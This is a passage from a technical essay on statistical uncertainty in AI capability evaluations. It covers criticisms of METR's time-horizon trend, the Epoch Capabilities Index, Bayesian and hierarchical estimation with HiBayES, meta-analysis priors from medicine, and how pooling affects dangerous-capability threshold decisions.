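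A bootstrap doesn't account for future changes in the trend itself, as Kwa and colleagues warned about their own projection. They extrapolated the long-run trend and projected, with 80% confidence, that the horizon would reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a frontier model will reach one month by about mid-2027, a year before the projected interval begins.

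### When models outgrow the tasks

The intervals for individual models are much wider than the interval for the slope, and they widened sharply as models began to solve the longest tasks.

| Model | Tasks in the suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 228 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 228 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
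| GPT-5 | 228 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and this narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. But Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been with the smaller suite.

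Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite was nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so the upper end of its time-horizon interval depends heavily on the five it never solved. If 228 tasks are redrawn at random with replacement, those five appear at most twice in total about 12% of the time and at least eight times about 13% of the time. When a redraw includes few failures on long tasks, the fitted curve falls slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the suite's longest task, which takes about 30 hours.

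In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models above that limit out of its trend. This avoids the unreliable measurements but also removes the best models, so the trend will tend to understate how fast time horizons grew.

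### Criticism of the small number of tasks

The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The post argues against drawing conclusions about AI timelines or the quality of individual models from so few tasks.

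Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, largely agrees about individual models. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But Kwa stands by the long-run slope. If GPT-2's horizon were three seconds instead of half a second, the slope would hardly change, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

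This defends the trend since 2019 well, but the trend since 2023 less well. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly by changing the tasks. One GPT-4 estimate fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR notes that the new doubling time is inside the old interval, but also that this interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. The new suite kept 155 of its 228 tasks from the old one, some of them modified, so the shift is more concerning than it looks.

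A few tasks can greatly change a frontier model's estimated time horizon. When METR's Barry removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop shows how much the estimate depends on a few tasks.

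### Criticism of the curve

The logistic curve assumes that success becomes almost certain on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy tasks. Each such failure counts heavily against the fit, so the best-fitting curve is flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% one.

Barry showed this by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty that flattened the curves, and correcting this in March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes mostly stay inside the published intervals, largely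 because the intervals are so wide.

Giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions on task families left out of the fitting. The noise from estimating a separate slope for each model apparently outweighs the reduction in error. However, a shared slope makes each model's estimate depend slightly on the other models in the table.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but let difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. Their estimates predicted success better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, mostly because of six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

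They found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding depends on the number of models, since it uses task difficulties estimated from 26 models. But the curve averages over many tasks, so it is more reliable than the difficulty estimate for any single task.

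The result affects the labels on METR's chart more than its trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their models' abilities without converting them to minutes, the values nearly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's line seems to track a general software ability quite well, even where its conversion to human time is inaccurate.

Others question how well the data can identify the shape of the growth. METR replies that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That rules out those two extremes, but a dozen points are too few to show whether growth is accelerating gently. Kwa notes that in one forecasting model, changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

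### Criticism of the human times

METR's method relies on a small sample of people instead of a small sample of models. Tasks typically have about four human attempts. METR lacked valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured times.

Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Random errors of this size make the longest recorded times too long on average, because a task can rank among the longest just because its length was overestimated. To correct for this, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding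 as much error as the data probably already contain had effects ranging from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase.

Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and on the longest tasks more than half of the people often failed. Kwa defends excluding the failures because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as giving up early to move on to better-paid tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, they would largely cancel, leaving its horizon 6% to 18% lower.

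The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The choice of people to time causes this kind of error if it affects all tasks equally. On a few of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

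Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. If the longest tasks took half as long as recorded, growth would be one doubling less than it appears. That is one of about 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, but one of only 6.5 from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, is concerned that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most long tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would also affect the slope.

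### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Longer tasks are expensive to write and to time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many existing benchmarks and needs no human timing. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as the major alternative to METR's measure. Both build on item response theory, but the index has no external scale such as human time.

The index treats each benchmark roughly as one large item in the two-parameter equation, which then gives an AI model's expected score instead of its chance of a correct answer. Fitting the equation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination together, so that the expected scores match the published ones. As in the joint fit of nine agent benchmarks, the benchmarks need some models in common.

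| | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Human working time | Scores of other models |
| Unit | Minutes or hours | Points on an arbitrary scale |
| Scoring one model alone | Possible | Possible only on benchmarks already calibrated on others |
| Weak point at the frontier | Few long tasks | Few models that link new benchmarks to old ones |

The number of linking models limits how accurately the index can place two benchmarks relative to each other. Suppose a model's result on a benchmark typically differs by 0.5 logits from what its capability implies. If k models took both benchmarks, the estimated difference in difficulty has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/k), which is 0.41 logits for three models, 0.20 for 12 and 0.10 for 50. Adding questions to either benchmark doesn't reduce this error.

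Errors also accumulate along a chain of benchmarks. If an old benchmark connects to a new one only through two others, with a different set of 12 models at each of the three links, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The newest links are usually the weakest. Older models score close to zero on a very hard new benchmark, so its estimated difficulty depends on the few frontier models that can solve some of it, which are also the models the benchmark is meant to measure.

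An interval for the index has to come from resampling both the benchmarks and the models, because resampling only one leaves out the other's uncertainty. Resampling the benchmarks shows whether a model's position depends on a few tests it happens to do well on. Resampling the models shows how firmly they link the benchmarks, though when there are few linking models, some resamples will lose the connection altogether. An interval for METR's trend likewise has to come from resampling both tasks and models.

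In November 2026, METR used the index to estimate how much AI had sped up AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. This is a ratio of two slopes, and the later slope covers only about a year of one company's models. The interval supports the claim that progress sped up, but the increase could be modest or very large.

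A high position on the index also has no direct practical meaning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

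## Bayesian estimation for small evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute

Resampling and the usual formulas tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. The main alternative is Bayesian estimation, for which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published a toolkit. How much Bayesian estimation helps depends on whether an evaluation has too few questions or too few models.

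### One model and a few questions

When a model answers 12 of 12 questions correctly, the usual interval has no width, as happened with item A in the invented matrix. A Bayesian interval avoids this problem. With a uniform prior and s correct answers to J questions, the posterior distribution for the model's accuracy is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + J − s, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval.

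Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages over many independent results are roughly normal. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in all, and measured each method's coverage.

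With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives coverage of about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with three. Half of all results on a three-question test are zero or three correct, which give an interval of zero width.

The bootstrap also had low coverage. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval both did well. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from the accuracy being tested. The usual formula calculates it from the observed score. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary.

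| Method | 95% interval for 12 correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 74% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 75.3% to 99.8% |

The main experiment favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as a prior. When the two match, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide. This error is fairly harmless, and it shrank with more questions.

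The Bayesian interval has a more serious problem with nearly perfect models. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% answers all 12 questions correctly about 99% of the time, and the interval then ends at 99.8%, below the true accuracy. Safety tests with rare failures often have this problem. The Wilson interval avoids it, as does the narrowest interval containing 95% of the posterior, which runs from 79% to 100%.

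For harder cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods. When questions came in clusters, such as several about one passage, only a Bayesian method designed for clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every test size. Bayesian methods also give the probability that one model is better than another. If two models answer 11 and 8 of 12 questions correctly, the probability that the first is better is 92% under uniform priors, although the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −10 to 50 percentage points.

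These methods help when J is small, but when N is only 12 models, they still can't precisely estimate a question's difficulty, a correlation between benchmarks or a trend.

### How HiBayES is built

The method for clustered questions gives each cluster its own success rate and draws these rates from a shared distribution. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole evaluations, in which runs are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. The framework was developed at the Institute and comes with a software package.

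In its simplest form, it describes one model's results in several domains with three lines:

- The number of correct answers in domain j follows a binomial distribution with success rate p_j.
- The log-odds of p_j equal d_j, the model's ability in that domain.
- The d_j come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The analyst puts priors on μ and σ and estimates all the parameters together by MCMC. The smaller σ is, the more similar the domains are, so each domain's estimate moves further from its separate score towards the average. More layers can be added to pool estimates across subjects, tasks or AI models in the same way.

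HiBayES also compares alternative sets of equations by the WAIC, a measure of how well each would predict new data. An analyst can use this to check, for instance, whether adding a term for reasoning effort improves the predictions.

### Three example evaluations

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated the model's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Conventional 95% intervals are almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars were much narrower, but they compared their 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which cover only about 68%.

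The overall score did differ. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions, while HiBayES's estimate is midway between the two domain scores. A plain average of the domain scores, 66%, also weights them equally, but the researchers object that it has no reliable standard error. That is true if coding and reasoning stand for a wider range of domains, but two domains give very little information about how much such domains vary, so the prior strongly influences the estimate.

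The prior on σ here was half-normal (a normal distribution centered on zero with its negative half folded over) with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 logits. But the two domains were 1.8 logits apart, which suggests a σ of about 1.3. I roughly calculate that, with this prior, the most probable σ given the data is only about 0.35. The prior hardly changed the domain scores, because each was based on more than a thousand questions.

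The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Ordinary t-tests and HiBayES both found GPT-4o better on two of them, DS-1000 and BoolQ. The researchers add that HiBayES shows a larger gap on DS-1000 than on BoolQ, but conventional intervals also show this, at about 9 to 17 points for DS-1000 and 3 to 7 points for BoolQ.

The third example used GAIA, one of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Four models attempted its 165 tasks, with about ten runs per task, and two of them (o1 and o3-mini) ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Under a binomial distribution, ten identical results count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each combination of model, task and effort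 its own success rate and allows many of these rates to be near 0% or 100%. The beta-binomial predicted the data better than the binomial, as measured by the WAIC.

More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. This is the most useful of the three examples because comparing average scores would have missed that the benefit depends on task difficulty and that repeated runs add little information.

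The evidence is weaker for the general claim that effort matters. The researchers compared a beta-binomial version with effort to binomial versions with and without it. They did not include a beta-binomial version without effort, which would have isolated the effect of effort under the better distribution. Only two models varied in effort, so the results don't show how much other models would benefit.

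One of the framework's decision rules is risky with few questions. Under this rule, two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model answers 9 of 12 questions correctly and another answers 600 of 1,000. Their intervals are 46% to 91% and 57% to 63%, so they count as equivalent, although the first model could easily be 25 points better. It is sounder to choose the largest gap that would be unimportant, such as 3 points, and calculate the probability that the true gap is smaller.

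None of the three examples tests the claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The smallest benchmark in the first two examples had 257 questions, and the third had thousands of results in total. Testing the claim would take a coverage simulation like the one by Bowyer and colleagues.

Two studies from 2026 use similar methods without HiBayES. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use generalized linear mixed models, a closely related family, to estimate item difficulty and how much each source contributes to the variation in benchmark results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares novices who had a language model's help with a group that used the internet, on five tasks. Its analysts fitted one model with a separate effect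 for each task and another that partially pooled the effects, and chose the second by cross-validation. In a summary of HiBayES, the AI Security Institute suggests that the framework could predict the results of such studies from automated benchmarks. The sample size for that prediction would be the number of AI models with both kinds of result, which is likely to be very small.

### Partial pooling by hand

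Suppose a model answers 16 of 20 questions correctly, a score of 80%, and the average for the group of models is 60%. The variance of the score from having few questions is s² = 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of σ, the pooled estimate is

estimate = 0.60 + w × (0.80 − 0.60), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

For σ = 0.10, w is 0.01/0.018, or 0.56, and the estimate is 71%.

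| Between-model standard deviation | Weight on the model's own score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 24% | 65% | 56% to 73% |
| 10 points | 56% | 71% | 58% to 84% |
| 20 points | 83% | 77% | 61% to 93% |
| No pooling | 100% | 80% | 62% to 98% |

Pulling the score down makes sense because a high score on 20 questions is partly luck. If 12 models all had a true accuracy of 60%, the highest score among them would average about 77%.

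However, the analyst has to estimate σ from the same models. Even if their accuracies were known exactly, 12 models would determine σ only to within a factor of about 0.7 to 1.7. If the estimate were 10 points, the true σ could be anywhere from 7 to 17 points, and the pooled accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 76%.

The problem is worse with only 20 questions, because luck alone spreads the scores by about 11 points, and the analyst has to subtract this from the observed spread. If the true σ is 10 points, a typical set of 12 scores is consistent with any σ from 0 to about 22 points. In about 12% of such evaluations, the observed spread is no larger than expected from luck, so a simple method estimates σ as zero and assigns every model the same accuracy.

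A prior on σ prevents this, but it can largely determine the result. HiBayES put half-normal priors on the standard deviation between models in log-odds, with a scale of 0.1 in its two-model example and 0.5 in its four-model example. The next table shows what different values of σ would mean for the model that scored 80%.

| σ in logits | Range containing 95% of models, around 60% | Estimate for the model that scored 80% |
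|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% to 65% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 36% to 80% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 17% to 91% | 76% |

With two models and 20 questions, the data would hardly change the prior, so a scale of 0.1 would remove almost all of one model's lead over the other. Hardy and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.78 logits between models in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data, and a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 assigns almost no probability to a value that large. The prior did little harm in the two-model example because the benchmarks were large, but reusing it for a small evaluation would badly distort the estimates.

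### Evidence from medicine with three to ten studies

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. A random-effects meta-analysis combines several trials of a treatment and assumes that each trial has its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution. The analyst has to estimate the spread of these effects, called heterogeneity, often from very few trials. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018) collected 40 meta-analyses from a German health agency for *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, and 21 of them combined only two studies.

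The equations are the same as in partial pooling, with trials in place of AI models and patients in place of questions. However, the medical simulations measure coverage for the average effect, not for each trial's effect, so they are most relevant to questions such as how much a new scaffold helps models on average.

Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) based two simulations in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* on trials of drugs that prevent rejection after liver transplants in children. One had six trials and a heterogeneity of 0.5 logits, and the other had three trials and a heterogeneity of 0.75. They ran each simulation 10,000 times. The lengths below are in logits.

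| Method for the 95% interval | Coverage, six trials | Average length | Coverage, three trials | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 93.1% | 1.28 | 91.7% | 2.51 |
| Knapp–Hartung | 98.0% | 1.71 | 99.9% | 5.58 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 95.5% | 1.30 | 94.2% | 2.38 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior, scale 1 | 97.8% | 1.55 | 98.0% | 3.00 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior from 0 to 4 | 99.0% | 1.91 | 100.0% | 4.84 |

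The normal formula first estimates the heterogeneity and then treats the estimate as exact. In the simulations, it used the common DerSimonian–Laird estimate, which was zero in 33% of those with six trials and 52% of those with three, even though the trials differed. The Knapp–Hartung method uses the t distribution, like the interval from one result per model family. It is safe, but with three trials its intervals were more than twice as long as those from the half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5.

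Friede and colleagues recommend half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5 or 1 for the heterogeneity between trials in rare diseases. Seide and colleagues explain that if the heterogeneity is 1 logit, the odds ratios of the middle 95% of trials span a factor of about 50. A scale of 0.5 gives a roughly 95% probability that the heterogeneity is below 1, and a scale of 1 raises that limit to 2.

The good coverage depends on the true heterogeneity being plausible under the prior. In further simulations with up to ten studies of unequal size, Seide and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals had better coverage than the normal formula in nearly all conditions, but that even their coverage could fall to 40% in extreme cases. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) explains that this can happen because Bayesian intervals have correct coverage on average over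 the prior, but can have too much or too little for any particular heterogeneity. It also warns that with little data, the result may mostly reflect the prior.

For AI models, a prior scale of 1 seems the safer default because groups of models often include both weak and strong systems. A scale of 0.5 may suit a group of similar frontier models. With fewer than about ten models, an analyst should report results under both scales to show whether the conclusions depend on the prior.

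The prior could also come from earlier data. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes how to build one from past meta-analyses. AI evaluators could do the same with the spread of scores on public benchmarks, as long as the earlier models covered a similar range of abilities to the models being tested. A prior built from a leaderboard of small and large models would pool the scores of close competitors too little.

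Some AI research already uses Bayesian estimation to avoid estimates of zero. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, separately estimates variation between language models, studies and training methods. Because it had few of each, it refitted its most complex version with Bayesian estimation to avoid overconfident results.

### Pooling question difficulty and discrimination

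An analyst can also pool information across questions with a hierarchical prior, which treats the difficulties of all questions as draws from one distribution and their discriminations as draws from another. The analyst then estimates the average and spread of each distribution. The GAIA example in HiBayES pools difficulties this way, so even a task that every model always fails gets a finite difficulty estimate. The calibration method that König, Spoden and Frey studied pools both difficulties and discriminations.

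The pooling formula shows what this can achieve with 12 models. Take the earlier standard errors for the difficulty of a question that 75% of models solve and for a discrimination of 1. Suppose that true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions and true discriminations have one of 0.3. Treating the errors as normal gives these typical errors:

| Quantity | Models | Error without pooling | Error with pooling | Weight on the question's own data |
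|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Discrimination | 12 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 13% |
| Discrimination | 100 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Discrimination | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 93% |

Pooling removes the infinite estimates of difficulty but otherwise improves them only a little. With answers from 12 models, it cuts the error in discrimination by almost two-thirds, to 0.28, but assigning every question the average discrimination without using the data would give an error of 0.30. Pooling therefore prevents absurd estimates but doesn't show which questions discriminate well, and the results will be close to those of a Rasch model.

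With 100 models, the prior has more real information to preserve. This is consistent with the split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who used many more than 12 models and found that priors helped a lot.

Having many questions helps to estimate how much the questions vary, but not how much the models vary. With 500 questions and 12 models, the estimated standard deviation of question difficulty would range from about 1.4 to 1.6 logits. The standard deviation of discrimination would still range from about 0.1 to 0.4, because most of the variation in the discrimination estimates is noise. In practice, both ranges are too narrow because the same 12 models answered every question, and each model's quirks affect many questions at once.

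### When the newest model is unlike the rest

Partial pooling treats models as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one model to do better than another. This assumption fits poorly when a new frontier model is grouped with older ones. Pooling will move its score towards theirs, which in a test of dangerous capabilities could hide the change the test was meant to detect.

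HiBayES uses 25% correct answers as an example of the threshold at which a model's capabilities become a concern. Suppose a new model completes 6 of 20 dangerous tasks, or 30%. With a uniform prior, the probability that its true success rate is above 25% is 74%. If the older models average 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a beta prior with that mean and standard deviation lowers the probability to about 12%.

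Part of this fall is justified, since a model with a true success rate of 15% would complete six or more of 20 tasks about 7% of the time. Pooling also reduces the average error across many models if the assumed distribution is about right, but the errors are largest for the most unusual models. Better estimates of other models give little reassurance to someone deciding whether one particular model is safe.

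Running more tasks weakens the pull. For 60 successes in 200 tasks, the probability of being above the threshold is about 76% with pooling and 95% without it. Adding tasks is often impractical for agent evaluations, though, because each task can cost hundreds of dollars.

A better prior would reflect what the analyst knows about the new model. It could be centered on the value predicted by a trend in release date or computing power, instead of on the older models' average. If the trend predicts 25% and the prior's standard deviation is again 5 points, the probability after 6 successes in 20 is about 58%. But the analyst has to estimate the trend from a few models, so the prior should be wider to allow for that uncertainty.

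The analyst can also replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, such as a t distribution. This makes rare, very different models more plausible, so a result far from the group's average is pulled less toward it. It helps only when the new model's own data clearly set it apart, which 6 successes in 20 don't do. A dozen models are also too few to estimate how heavy the tails should be.

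An analyst checking a model against a safety threshold should therefore report both the unpooled and pooled results. When they differ as much as 74% and 12%, the conclusion depends mainly on how closely the analyst assumes the new model resembles the older ones, and results from more tasks would be a better basis for a decision than either number.
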